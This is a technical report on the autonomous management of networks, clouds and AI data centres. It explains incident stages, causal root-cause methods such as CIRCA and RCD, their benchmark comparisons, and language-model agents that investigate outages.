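# Autonomous management of networks, clouds and AI data centres: causal diagnosis, failure anticipation and safety requirements

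## How networks, clouds and AI data centres are run, and what automating them means

Autonomous infrastructure management is the use of software to find and repair faults without a person directing each step. This report covers its use in telecom networks, clouds, and the data centres that train and run AI models. Something in these systems is nearly always broken, such as a cut cable, a failed disk or a bad configuration. Most of these faults never affect customers. Operations teams have to notice the ones that will, find out what happened and restore service. Software has done parts of this work for decades. More recently, some of it has begun to decide on its own what to investigate and, in a few cases, what to change.

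### What operators watch and what they can change

The operator of a telecom network watches routers and the links between them for congestion, delay and lost packets. In a mobile network, the operator also watches radio cells, the areas that individual antennas serve, for crowding and dropped calls. To fix these problems, the operator can reroute traffic, change a cell's transmit power or antenna tilt, or shift users to a neighbouring cell. Each of these changes affects other parts of the network, because traffic that leaves one link or cell moves to another.

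A cloud provides computing over a network. A product that looks like one website is usually many small services that call each other, each running as several copies on virtual machines (software computers that share physical hardware). Operators watch response times, error rates and load. They can restart a copy, add more copies, redirect traffic, edit a configuration or roll back a release (return to the previous version). What operators can see and do depends on the kind of cloud, as Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*. In "serverless" clouds, the provider runs a customer's functions on machines that the customer never sees. The customer can roll back a function but generally cannot restart a particular machine, and the provider may hold the decisive evidence about a fault.

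An AI data centre contains accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic of AI models, connected by a very fast internal network called the interconnect. Operators monitor chip temperatures, memory errors, faulty links, power draw and cooling. They can take a chip out of service, restart a training job from its last saved state, cap power or adjust the cooling. A large training job may synchronise thousands of accelerators, so one slow chip can delay the rest. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, places communication links, power sources and cooling airflow in the environment a system depends on. The operator of an AI data centre often has to manage these too. If a chip overheats because a cooling pump is failing, a diagnosis limited to the chip may miss the cause.

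Operators know all this only through telemetry, the measurements a running system emits. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source toolkit for collecting this data, describes three forms. Metrics are numbers over time, such as memory use. Logs are text records of events. Traces record the path of one request through many services. All three have gaps. Systems often keep only a sample of their traces, clocks on different machines disagree, and some evidence arrives too late to inform a decision. Zhao and colleagues conclude that better reasoning cannot make up for a missing measurement. When one is missing, a diagnostic system has to request another measurement or report that the evidence does not distinguish between the remaining explanations.

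Changes go through the control plane, the software that configures infrastructure. The data plane carries the traffic or does the computing. According to AWS's *Control planes and data planes*, the terms come from routers, where the data plane moves packets according to rules that the control plane creates and distributes. In a cloud, launching a virtual machine is a control-plane action. This matters for automation because software that can write to the control plane can alter many machines at once, while software that only reads telemetry can at worst lead someone to a wrong conclusion.

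### When a service counts as broken

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish between failures, errors and faults. A failure is a departure from correct service, an error is an incorrect internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the defect or adverse condition that causes the error. Faults can lie dormant for a long time, and many errors never affect anything outside the system. The paper defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so identifying one is a judgement, whether a person or software does it.

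Operators need a target to decide whether service is bad enough to act on. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of its handbook on running large services, defines a service-level objective (SLO) as a target value or range for some measure of service quality. For example, an SLO might require a service to answer 99.9% of requests within 300 milliseconds. The target uses a percentage because an average can hide slow requests. In one of Google's illustrations, a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds but 5% take 20 times as long, and an alarm on the average would miss large changes among the slow ones. An SLO of 99.9% also allows one request in a thousand to miss the target. Google calls this allowance the error budget, and advises against a target of 100% because it slows down new releases and leads teams to expensive, overcautious designs.

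Zhao and colleagues define an incident as a period in which service violates an operational objective or credibly threatens to. Because a credible threat is enough, an incident can begin before any user notices anything.

### One incident from beginning to end

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the idea with a payment service. Its owners release a new version that keeps objects in a cache (data held in memory for reuse) with no size limit. Nothing looks wrong until memory fills and the program stalls more and more for garbage collection, which frees memory no longer in use. Payment calls slow down. The checkout service, which waits on those calls, times out on some of them and retries, adding work when the payment service is least able to handle it. Latency, the time a request takes, climbs until it breaches the SLO, and customers abandon their orders.

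The fault here is the missing limit, the error is a memory full of objects that the program should have dropped, and the failure is the slow response. For checkout, however, the slow payment service is an external fault, so two teams can correctly name different faults for the same incident.

The survey divides the response into six stages: detect, triage, localise, diagnose, mitigate and learn. Detection establishes that service is abnormal, when the problem began and how bad it is. In this case an alarm goes off on checkout latency, some distance from the fault. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues), in which Google engineers describe their own tools, notes that such alarms mostly catch kinds of failure that someone has met before. Statistical detectors can mistake a feature launch or an ordinary shift in traffic for a failure. Google has therefore added a tool, Detectr,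 that groups complaints from support tickets, forums and social media into outage reports. A cluster of customers complaining that they cannot pay would be a signal even if every metric looked normal.

Triage groups related alerts into one incident and gives it a severity and an owner. For example, the payment, checkout and order-handling services may all raise alerts within minutes of each other, and a person or program has to recognise them as one problem. Assigning the incident to the checkout team would waste time, because the fault is not in their code.

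Localisation ranks the places to look for the fault. Traces would show that slow checkouts spend their time waiting for payment. A dependency graph, a map of which components call or rely on others, narrows the search further. The graph alone does not show what caused what. In this incident, slowness spreads from payment to checkout, while retries travel from checkout to payment and make the slowness worse.

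Diagnosis has to explain, with evidence, how each event led to the next. In this case, memory began to grow after the release, then came the stalls, the slow calls and finally the retries. Operators need this account to identify the root cause, which is roughly the earliest condition in the chain that they could have acted on, here the release.

Mitigation is any action that restores service, whether or not it removes the cause. In a walk-through of a simulated outage, Google Cloud puts mitigation before fixing the code and describes a fixed set of standard actions, including draining traffic, rolling back, restarting and adding capacity. For the payment service, restarting clears the memory and lowers latency, but only until the cache fills again. Adding capacity spreads the load over more copies, but they all have the same fault. Rolling back removes the fault, but the incident is not over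 until latency is back within the SLO and the queues that built up behind the service have returned to an acceptable level.

The stages do not always come in this order. Responders under pressure often restart the system before investigating, which makes the fault harder to diagnose because actions change the evidence as well as the system. A restart erases the memory contents that would have shown the cache to be the cause.

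Learning means making a lasting change after an incident is resolved, such as adding a test that fails when the cache grows without limit, adding an alarm on memory growth, or correcting the runbook, the written procedure that responders follow. Whether the same problem comes back, and how long it lasts if it does, shows how well the change worked.

Each stage needs its own measure. Researchers score localisation by how high the true cause ranks in a list of candidates. Mitigation has to meet a harder standard, because it must restore the system without causing damage elsewhere. A good localisation score is no evidence of how well mitigation will work.

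### From the autonomic loop to agents

In March 2001 Paul Horn, IBM's senior vice president of research, proposed computing systems that would manage themselves according to goals set by administrators. He called the idea autonomic computing, after the part of the nervous system that regulates the heartbeat without conscious attention. That October IBM published a manifesto warning of a software complexity crisis. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) described an architecture that later work still draws on. It pairs each managed element, such as a server or a database, with an autonomic manager that runs a loop of four phases: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. All four phases use a shared store of knowledge about the system.

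*Distributed Control Loop Patterns* describes a loop in which monitoring detects symptoms through sensors, analysis turns them into a request for change, planning works out the change and execution carries it out. For the payment service, monitoring would detect rising memory use and latency. Analysis would find that the service is on course to breach its SLO and request a change. Planning would select a rollback, and execution would send the command to the control plane. Monitoring would then show whether the rollback worked. Operation is a closed loop when software completes all four steps without human approval of the individual action.

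Autonomic computing made detection, decision, action and checking parts of one continuous loop, but the loop's actions can only be as good as its analysis. Google's handbook describes nearly the same four steps. For a service with rising latency, its example is to test whether the servers are short of processor time and then add servers. If a manager applied that plan to the payment service without the test, it would add more servers with the same memory leak. Kephart and Chess expected self-managing systems to greatly reduce human error, but also to magnify the consequences of any mistake people make in specifying their goals.

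The next step was AIOps (artificial intelligence for IT operations), a label that the research firm Gartner introduced in 2016 for methods some of which already existed. AIOps added statistical models that learn from telemetry to tell normal from abnormal behaviour, so engineers no longer have to write every rule by hand. These models score how unusual a metric is, sort alerts or rank suspect services. Later models also account for dependencies between services. Most are still fixed pipelines that put the same kinds of data through the same model at every incident. A pipeline that does not take in deployment records cannot identify a bad release, even one that would be obvious to anyone who checked.

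Operational agents, which usually run on language models, added the ability to choose each observation based on the last one. If checkouts are slow, an agent might query traces, see that payment calls take up most of the time, ask what has changed in the payment service, find a new release and then compare memory use before and after it. It might also stop and hand over to a person if the evidence is too weak. Zhao and colleagues define an agent by this conditional path rather than by its fluency in language. They count the generations differently, splitting AIOps into models that score telemetry and models that also use service structure, and they treat agents as an extension of the autonomic loop. They still consider older, specialised models better for scoring large volumes of measurements, and language models more useful for interpreting alerts and deciding what to examine next.

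### Fixed automation and systems that choose

Plenty of software already changes production systems without human approval. A script may restart a program whenever its memory use passes a threshold. An autoscaler adds copies of a service when load rises and removes them when it falls. Both can operate as closed loops, but neither chooses among explanations or remedies, because an engineer made those choices when writing the rule. In the payment incident, the script, working as designed, would restart the service repeatedly. The autoscaler, also working as designed, might respond to the load from retries by adding copies that also fill up.

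A tool's permission to act is separate from its ability to diagnose. A script may be allowed to change production without being able to diagnose the incident, while a tool that investigates well may only be allowed to read. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe two Google tools that investigate incidents, only one of which can make changes. AI Alert, which has read-only access, intercepts an alert before it reaches a person, spends around two minutes gathering recent changes, logs, dependencies and similar past incidents, and attaches what it finds. AI Operator also investigates, then selects a mitigation, waits to see whether the alert clears, and investigates again if it does not. It acts on its own in minor incidents, needs a person's approval for critical operations, and hands the incident to a person when it cannot find the cause. Kephart and Chess predicted much the same progression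 two decades earlier, with software first collecting information, then advising, and finally making lower-level decisions itself.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue for going beyond scripts. They say Google's services have outgrown what deterministic automation can fully handle, and that AI coding tools will make this worse, as organisations aim for up to four times the development output. This is a company's argument for its own programme, and the fourfold figure is a target. But the problem is real, because a rule covers only the situations its author thought of, and a system that changes daily keeps producing others.

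How far an operator should rely on a system that chooses its own actions depends on whether it can find causes, whether it can anticipate failures, and when it may act alone. In the payment incident, finding the cause means identifying the release even though the alarm went off at checkout. Anticipating the failure means recognising the danger of the filling memory while there is still time to prevent a failure. Even if the system can do both, the operator must still decide when it may act alone. For example, the software might correctly identify the release as the cause and propose rolling it back, but if other teams have shipped changes in the meantime, the rollback could also remove a security patch.

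## What counts as the cause of an outage, and how software infers it

Zhao and colleagues define the root cause as the earliest point in the investigated chain of causes where an operator could have intervened. Under that definition, the root cause of the payment incident was the release that put an unlimited cache into production. Engineers and monitoring tools often use other definitions, which can give different answers for the same outage.

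### Which condition to call the cause

The habit of looking for whatever went wrong first can mislead, because the earliest event may have played no part in the outage or may be something the operator cannot change. Suppose a certificate warning appeared in the logs two minutes before the release, but nothing that followed depended on it. The warning is then not part of the causal chain. If a heatwave overloads a data centre's cooling, the weather is part of the chain and came first, but the operator can only act on the cooling.

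Monitoring tools often rank components by how far they deviate from normal. In the payment incident, this would rank the slow calls above the growing memory use. Zhao and colleagues note that retries, queues and calls that do not wait for an answer can make a component affected by a fault look worse than the one that caused it.

Another test is whether the outage would have happened without the condition. The missing cache limit passes, but so do the customers' traffic, the electricity supply and checkout's reliance on payment. The test can also exclude real causes. If two bad releases had gone out in the same hour, and either could have filled the memory alone, neither would pass, because the other would still have caused the outage.

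A more basic objection is that complex systems rarely fail from a single cause. Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that a well-defended system fails only when several small faults combine. Each fault is necessary but none is sufficient alone, so he considered it a mistake to call any one of them the root cause. The payment incident fits this description quite well. The cache did much of its damage through checkout's retries, and trying the release on a few machines first might have exposed the problem.

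Zhao and colleagues accept that several conditions may jointly cause an incident and that a diagnosis may have to name more than one. This does not fully answer Cook, because the "earliest" condition depends on how far back anyone looks. An investigator could go past the release to the code review that let it through, and then to the deadline that rushed the review. Because the definition says "investigated", the search stops where the evidence ends, and for software that evidence is usually telemetry and change records. This is good enough for a responder who has ten minutes to restore service, since they can undo the release, but it is often too narrow for preventing the next outage.

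### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

Most of the methods in this section rest on structural causal models, a framework associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A structural causal model gives each variable an equation:

v = f(parents of v, u)

The parents are the variable's direct causes among the variables in the model, and u stands for everything else that affects it. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child produces a causal graph. For the payment service, memory use might be a function of traffic, and latency might be a function of memory use and traffic.

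These equations let us distinguish observing a variable's value from setting it. P(Y given X = x) is the probability of Y in the cases where X happened to equal x. P(Y given do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if someone set X to x from outside the system, which replaces X's equation and leaves the others unchanged.

An autoscaler's records can make extra copies of a service look harmful even when they help. Suppose a service is busy half the time. The autoscaler runs eight copies in 90% of busy minutes and 10% of quiet ones, and four copies otherwise. In busy minutes, responses are slow 50% of the time with four copies and 20% with eight. In quiet minutes, the figures are 5% and 2%. In the records, the service is slow in 18.2% of the minutes with eight copies and only 9.5% of the minutes with four, because most of the minutes with eight copies are busy ones. If an operator fixed the number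 of copies regardless of load, the service would be slow 11% of the time with eight and 27.5% with four. A program that learned only from the records might remove copies from an overloaded service.

A counterfactual goes further and describes what would have happened in one particular case. For example, given that latency was 530 milliseconds at 3.05 pm, what would it have been at that minute with the old release? To answer, one uses the observations to work out the unmeasured influences u at that minute, changes the release in the model, and recomputes latency with the same u. This requires the model's equations or close approximations of them.

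Li, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Causal Inference-Based Root Cause Analysis for Online Service Systems with Intervention Recognition* that, under their assumptions, a diagnostic program needs knowledge about interventions to locate a fault, but does not need to answer counterfactual questions, the hardest of the three kinds.

### A fault as an unplanned intervention

The proof treats a fault as an unintended intervention. The faulty release changed how the payment service uses memory, so the same traffic now takes up more of it. Latency rose because memory use, one of its parents in the causal graph, rose. The release did not change how latency depends on memory.

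Li and colleagues turn this into a criterion. A metric is a root-cause metric if, and only if, its distribution given its parents differs from what it was in normal operation. Everything downstream may take extreme values, but it takes the values one would expect from its parents. Their method, CIRCA, applies the criterion in four steps:

1. Build the graph. Operators sort each metric into traffic, saturation (how much of a resource is in use), latency or errors. CIRCA assumes that traffic affects the other three, that saturation affects latency, and that errors come last. Between services, a caller's traffic affects the traffic of the service it calls, and latency passes back to the caller.
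2. Fit a regression that predicts each metric from its parents, using data from before the fault. The default reference period starts two hours before detection.
3. Compare each metric with its prediction during the fault. The difference is the residual. CIRCA divides it by the usual size of such errors and keeps the largest result as the metric's score.
4. Rule out metrics that score below three. Raise each remaining score by the highest score among the metrics it affects, so that a parent tends to rank above its child when both look abnormal.

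Here is the payment incident with invented numbers, a few minutes after the release and before checkout's retries have any effect. Memory is normally 1 GB plus 0.01 GB for each request per second. Payment latency is 100 milliseconds, plus 16 milliseconds for every 0.1 GB of memory beyond what the traffic accounts for, because garbage collection then takes longer. Checkout calls payment twice, so its latency is 50 milliseconds plus twice the payment latency. CIRCA would have to learn these relations from data.

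| Metric | Normal average and spread | During the incident | Distance from average, in spreads | Predicted from parents | Usual prediction error | Residual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (requests per second) | 200 ± 40 | 220 | 0.5 | 200 (no parents) | 40 | 0.5 |
| Memory (GB) | 3.0 ± 0.4 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.05 | 16 |
| Payment latency (ms) | 100 ± 10 | 234 | 13.4 | 228 | 6 | 1.0 |
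| Checkout latency (ms) | 250 ± 25 | 530 | 11.2 | 518 | 15 | 0.8 |

Payment latency is furthest from its average, followed by checkout latency. Memory use, at 4 GB, is not abnormal under the common rule of three standard deviations, because it often reaches that level when traffic is near 300 requests per second. But traffic is only 220 requests per second, which accounts for 3.2 GB, and the remaining 0.8 GB is 16 times the usual prediction error. Payment latency is extreme, but it is within 6 milliseconds of the value expected for a payment service using that much memory.

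The result is a metric, so a person or program still has to check the deployment records to find out what changed the service's memory use.

Li and colleagues simulated 1,000 faults in systems of 50 metrics. In just 20 of them, a small change in the cause produced a large change in the service. Ranking metrics by how anomalous they were never put the true cause first in those 20 faults, whereas the residual method always did when it had the correct graph.

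### When the fault lies outside past experience

The worked example favours CIRCA by assuming that each extra 0.1 GB of memory still adds 16 milliseconds to payment latency at levels far beyond the normal data. In practice, garbage collection delays tend to grow disproportionately as memory fills. If payment latency had reached 600 milliseconds, its residual score would have been 62, well above memory's 16. The fourth step would then correct the diagnosis by adding 62 to memory's score.

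Li and colleagues found the same problem in a real Oracle database failure. The administrators had labelled a metric called "log file sync" as the cause, but it scored about 1,639, while a metric it affects scored about 5,390. Adding the affected metric's score to that of "log file sync" ranked "log file sync" first.

This adjustment builds in a preference for upstream explanations. If payment latency had its own fault and memory happened to be slightly abnormal as well, the same step could wrongly rank memory as the cause. The adjustment also accounts for most of CIRCA's advantage on real data. The researchers tested CIRCA on 99 failures from Oracle databases at a large bank, using 197 kinds of metric. Its top-1 recall (roughly, how often the labelled cause comes first) was 0.404, against 0.323 for ranking by anomaly alone, which is the 25% relative improvement reported in the paper's abstract.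 With the residuals but without the adjustment, recall was 0.328, hardly better than the simple ranking. Li and colleagues say the adjustment needs checking on more real data.

Counterfactual methods have a similar weakness, because they use equations fitted to normal data to describe very abnormal conditions. *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis using In-Distribution Interventions* (2025) proposes a method, IDI, to avoid this. IDI checks whether repairing a suspected cause would have removed the failure, and for the true cause, this check uses the fitted equations only within the range of the normal data. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, the error of counterfactual methods grows with the distance between normal and anomalous data, which can be very large in an outage. IDI's error depends instead on how much the unmeasured influences vary. IDI should therefore help most with extreme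 faults, and less where unmeasured influences drive much of the system's behaviour.

### Searching without the whole graph

CIRCA requires someone to supply a graph. In *Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Microservices through Causal Discovery*, Ikram, Chakraborty and colleagues take the same view of a fault but try to do without a supplied graph. Their method, RCD, combines normal and faulty data into one table and adds a variable, F, which is 0 for normal rows and 1 for faulty ones. F represents the failure, and the task is to find which metrics it affects directly.

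RCD does this by testing whether a metric still depends on F once other metrics are taken into account. Payment latency differs between the two periods, but the difference disappears among minutes with the same memory use and traffic, so F does not act on latency directly. Memory use still differs between the periods at equal traffic, so it remains linked to F.

Testing every combination of metrics would take too long, so RCD splits them at random into small groups, of five in most of the experiments, and looks for F's targets in each. It pools the remaining candidates, regroups them and repeats until few are left. If payment latency lands in a group without memory, it stays a candidate after the first round because no other metric in the group explains its change. RCD should rule it out in a later round, when it is in the same group as memory. RCD also runs only the tests that involve F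 and does not learn how the other metrics affect each other. On simulated systems with 500 metrics, it took about 22 seconds, while a version that learned the full graph needed more than 150 minutes.

RCD's top-1 recall was 98% on simulated data. When the researchers injected processor overloads and memory leaks into Sock Shop, a demonstration web shop with 13 services, recall ranged from 11% to 71%, depending on the service and the fault. Each Sock Shop case had only five minutes of normal data and five minutes of faulty data, compared with 10,000 samples of each in the simulations.

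### Where infrastructure breaks the assumptions

Both methods assume that no unmeasured factor affects two of the metrics at once. Shared hardware often breaks this assumption. If two services use the same failing disk, both slow down, and if nobody measures the disk, the method may name both as causes or treat one as the cause of the other. Ikram and colleagues suspect a similar problem in one of the three real outages they studied. A queue had got stuck, and RCD ranked the queue's memory and load among the three most likely causes, but it ranked a cache that was not at fault first. In another outage, the faulty component belonged to the cloud provider and sent no telemetry to the customer. RCD named the customer's service that depended on it, which is a useful lead but not the cause.

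The graph must also have no cycles, but checkout's retries create one because payment's latency and its traffic each raise the other. Suppose that in the worked example retries push traffic from 220 to 400 requests per second and the other residual scores stay the same. Traffic has no parents in the graph, so CIRCA treats the increase as an outside change and gives it a score of 5. The fourth step then adds memory's 16 to traffic's score, for a total of 21, while memory gets 17. CIRCA therefore ranks a surge in demand as the most likely cause. An operator who believed this might turn customers away while the bad release kept running.

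One way to remove the cycle is to split it over time, so that latency in one second affects retries in the next. This works only if measurements are taken more often than the loop repeats. Li and colleagues sampled once a minute, which they describe as typical for online services, but many rounds of retries can happen in that time. They think slow sampling may also explain why CloudRanger's scoring method had a top-1 recall of only 0.086 on the bank's one-minute data. CloudRanger, an older method that takes a random walk over a causal graph, achieved its best published result with samples every five seconds.

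These methods also assume that the system is stable. In practice, autoscalers add copies, schedulers move them between machines, and teams ship new versions, sometimes several times a day, so a graph or regression from this morning may already be out of date. A harmless release can also change how a service uses memory, which meets CIRCA's criterion just as a harmful release would. CIRCA detects that a mechanism has changed, but this does not establish that the change caused the outage. If two mechanisms changed in the same ten minutes, the residuals alone may not be enough to identify the cause.

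### Why a map of dependencies is not enough

Operators usually have a dependency graph already, but it differs from a causal graph. Its arrows show which services call which, while effects can travel in either direction. In the payment incident, slowness spread from called services to their callers, and retries spread from callers to the services they called. Each pair of services therefore needs different causal arrows for different metrics. The dependency graph also omits some causal links, such as those between services that never call each other but compete for the same processor. Ikram and colleagues, in criticising CIRCA, also point out that some calls pass on little delay. A slow service delays its caller only if the caller waits for the reply.

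In *Causely*, Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026) describe a product sold by their company that keeps the two kinds of graph separate. The topology graph records what exists and how it is connected, such as which services call each other and which machines they run on. The causality graph links possible root causes to symptoms, each with a probability that the cause produces the symptom. The software builds the causality graph from the topology graph, using a library of rules about how particular failures spread. It then chooses the cause that best explains the current symptoms. Because the causal knowledge comes from the rules, the software may miss a failure that no rule covers, even if the topology graph is complete.

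### Settling the matter by experiment

When telemetry fits several explanations, an operator can put the do-operator into practice by deliberately changing something and observing the result. Suppose the payment incident could be due to a memory leak in the new release or a surge in demand. The operator could pick two of the service's copies at random, restart one on the old version and the other on the new version, and send both the same share of traffic. If memory climbs only in the copy running the new version, demand cannot be the reason. Both copies need the restart because restarting clears memory, which would make the old version look better if only its copy were restarted.

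Another probe is to stop sending requests to one copy. If its memory stays full while it is idle, current traffic is not filling it. Switching off retries for a small share of checkouts would show how much of the extra traffic comes from retries. These changes are small and easy to reverse, but taking one copy out of service moves its load to others that are already under strain.

If only some copies of the software have received a release, an operator can compare them with the rest without running a separate experiment. The comparison is weaker if the release went to one region first, because regions also differ in their traffic.

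Operators can also test the arrows of a causal graph directly before anything breaks, by adding a delay to one service in a quiet hour and recording which others slow down. Ikram and colleagues note that data from interventions is strictly more informative about causes than observation alone, but a large system would need many such experiments. Lee, Zhou and Kocaoglu, in *Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Microservices via Bayesian Root Cause Discovery* (2026), object that many earlier methods need either the complete causal graph or a large number of interventions after the failure. Their method learns a partial graph while the system is healthy, leaving the direction of some links open, and then uses Bayesian inference to search for the cause. It therefore does not have to assume directions that the data cannot establish. Choosing a good probe during an incident is a different skill, which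 developers now ask of language-model agents.

### How the methods compare

Most new methods do well in the paper that introduces them. In *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference*, Pham, Ha and Zhang (2024) tested nine algorithms that learn causal graphs and 21 methods that diagnose failures under the same conditions. They used simulated data and three demonstration applications, which were the online shops Sock Shop and Online Boutique and a 64-service booking system called Train Ticket. In the applications, they injected faults such as memory leaks and network delays into five services. They also included a method that guesses at random, which they believe no earlier study had done.

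The graph-learning algorithms did poorly. Pham and colleagues scored them from 0 to 1 on how accurately they identified links and their directions. The best score was 0.54 on simulated systems with 10 metrics and 0.38 on those with 50, and a real system has far more. Most of the diagnostic methods that depend on such graphs did little or no better than guessing.

Five methods did better overall, but none was best everywhere. The table shows four of them. The scores average recall over the top one to top five suspects, and the ranges cover the five kinds of fault injected into Train Ticket. The last column shows the results when the researchers gave each method a failure time 60 seconds late.

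| Method | Simulated data, RCD's generator (10 metrics) | Simulated data, CIRCA's generator (10 metrics) | Train Ticket, correct failure time | Train Ticket, 60 seconds late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.06–0.08 | not applicable |
| RCD | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.01–0.31 | 0.09–0.19 |
| CIRCA, with a learned graph | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.57–0.93 | 0–0.10 |
| NSigma, no graph | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.61–0.96 | 0–0.12 |
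| BARO, no graph | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.72–0.99 |

RCD performs very well on data from its own generator but close to chance on data from CIRCA's. A good score on simulated data is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a real system, and Pham and colleagues conclude the same.

The strong results of NSigma and BARO are more awkward for causal methods, because neither builds a causal graph. NSigma ranks metrics by how far they moved from their normal average. BARO does much the same with medians, which are less affected by outliers. Each takes about a hundredth of a second. CIRCA took about an hour on Train Ticket, though it had to learn its graph first.

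One reason not to dismiss causal reasoning here is that Pham and colleagues had no call graph to give CIRCA, so they ran it on a graph from one of the algorithms that had done badly. On simulated data with 50 metrics, CIRCA scored 0.06, the same as guessing. Li and colleagues gave their residual method the correct graph in a similar simulation, and its top-5 recall was 0.95. The two measures differ, but not enough to explain so wide a gap. A wrong graph can be worse than none, since NSigma, which uses no graph, scored 0.85 on the same data as CIRCA.

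The other reason is that the injected faults act directly on the metrics. A tool that overloads a service's processor raises that service's processor metric, so the cause is also likely to be the largest anomaly. The payment incident was harder because memory moved within its usual range. If real outages are often like that, these tests overstate how well the simple methods work, but injected faults can't show how common such outages are.

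The 60-second error matters because a responder rarely knows exactly when a failure began. If the estimated start time is too late, the sample meant to represent normal operation includes some data from the failure. CIRCA and NSigma, which rely on averages and standard deviations, then do only about as well as guessing on Train Ticket. Waiting for more data helps some methods, but not these two. RCD's score on one Online Boutique dataset rose from 0.13 to 0.79 with 600 data points instead of 60. Collecting that data takes ten minutes instead of one, which would delay diagnosis by nine minutes during an outage.

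*RCAEval* (Pham, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a later and wider benchmark. It packages 735 failures from the same three applications, covering 11 types of fault, with 15 existing methods. Of these failures, 375 have only metrics, 270 also have logs and traces, and the last 90 involve bugs in the code, such as a missing function call, which earlier datasets lacked. The published results cover only the 90 Train Ticket failures in the group of 270. They include no scores for code bugs, although bugs in new releases are a common reason for outages.

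On those 90 failures, CIRCA's score fell from 0.46 to 0.13 when Pham and colleagues added data from logs and traces to the metrics, while RCD's rose from 0.13 to 0.54. TraceRCA, which follows the paths of individual requests, scored 0.77. More telemetry does not reliably improve a diagnosis, and a method that suits the evidence may matter more than a sophisticated causal model. These results all come from web applications. Neither benchmark tests a mobile network or a cluster of AI accelerators, where shared radio spectrum, power and cooling create many more of the hidden links that these methods assume do not exist.

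In June 2026, *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) presented the comparison again and still described large systems as a great challenge for causal methods. Zhao and colleagues recommend using causal graphs to start an investigation and explain its result, with the assumptions open to inspection. In the payment incident, an engineer who saw that the graph had no arrow from checkout's latency back to payment's traffic would know to distrust a surge in demand as the diagnosis.

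## Language-model agents as investigators of incidents

A causal algorithm such as CIRCA works on the metrics that someone has chosen for it. It cannot fetch another metric, read the code of the latest release or look up a similar incident from last month. A language-model agent can do all of this because it chooses each query after seeing the result of the last one. It can also go wrong in more ways, by misjudging what to look at as well as what the evidence means.

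### How an investigation proceeds

Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that decides at each step whether to make a query, run a test, take an action, hand over to a person or stop. The decision depends on its current candidate causes, the evidence so far and the tools it may use. For each candidate, they recommend recording the evidence for and against it, the symptoms it doesn't explain and the observation that would best distinguish it from the other candidates. Without such a record, the agent tends to base every later query on the first plausible explanation.

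Suppose an agent starts on the payment incident with three explanations for the slow calls. It gives the new release a probability of 0.4, a surge in demand 0.4, and a failing disk that payment shares with another service 0.2. Searching checkout's logs for timeouts would be easy but useless, because all three explanations predict timeouts. A better query compares payment's memory use before and after the release, at equal traffic. Say that a rise would show up with probability 0.9 if the release is at fault and 0.1 if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, finding a rise lifts the release to

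(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.86

If there is no rise, the probability that the release caused the incident drops to 0.07, compared with 0.62 for the surge and 0.31 for the disk. The next query should then distinguish between the surge and the disk as causes.

Language-model agents usually make this choice in words rather than by calculation. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among four agents. The Observer keeps the list of hypotheses and decides what to do next, but cannot run commands. The Probe runs read-only commands on the Observer's instructions, and the Compressor shortens the output. The Observer works from this shortened output and brief summaries of earlier steps. It can then order another probe, have the Executor make a change, or submit its answer. Compression keeps the Observer's input manageable, but a detail that the Compressor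 drops cannot affect the diagnosis unless the Probe fetches it again.

Knowing when to stop is difficult too. Zhao and colleagues want agents to stop when the evidence distinguishes one explanation from the others, and to hand over when no available query can do so. They would count a well-judged handover as a correct outcome. Agents also have to recognise when nothing is wrong. Dalal and colleagues, benchmarking their own company's product, asked agents about a healthy demonstration application. Without the product, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged 348 seconds per question, almost four times as long as it spent on a real fault. An agent can stop searching once it finds a fault, but no single reading shows that an entire system is healthy.

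### What an agent adds to a causal algorithm, and what it gives up

In the worked example, CIRCA identified payment's memory use, but somebody still had to find out what had changed it. An agent can then query the deployment records, open the code of the new release and find the cache with no size limit. Zhao and colleagues describe a system, COCA, that diagnoses faults from issue reports and source code when there is no live telemetry.

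Runbooks can help an agent decide where to look. Flow-of-Action, another system in the survey, builds standard operating procedures into the agent's loop. It located 64.01% of the faults injected into a testbed, against 35.50% for an agent without the procedures. The benefit depends on keeping the procedures up to date, because a runbook written for an older architecture can lead the agent to look in the wrong place or include a step that is now unsafe.

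An agent is somewhat less transparent than a causal algorithm. CIRCA makes few enough assumptions to list and check, such as that the graph has no cycles. An agent may assume that a service is healthy when it has stopped sending data, without stating that assumption.

Using a language-model agent also makes diagnosis less repeatable. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran one agent five times on the same 400 incidents. It named the right service in 43.5% of them on average, and this share barely changed between runs. But it was right at least once in 62.3%, so on at least 18.8% of the incidents it was right in some runs and wrong in others. CIRCA, given the same graph and data, would return the same ranking every time.

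Yang and colleagues report that AOI solved 66.3% of 86 tasks in AIOpsLab, a test environment for operational agents, but they count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. The score therefore does not measure how often a single attempt succeeds, and a responder with five conflicting answers would not know which one to believe.

### OpenRCA and the scores since

Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) tests agents on 335 failures from three enterprise software systems, with more than 68 GB of telemetry. The agent must identify one or more of the failure's time, component and reason, depending on the question. When the benchmark came out in January 2025, the best agent solved 11.34% of the failures. It ran Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and wrote its own analysis code.

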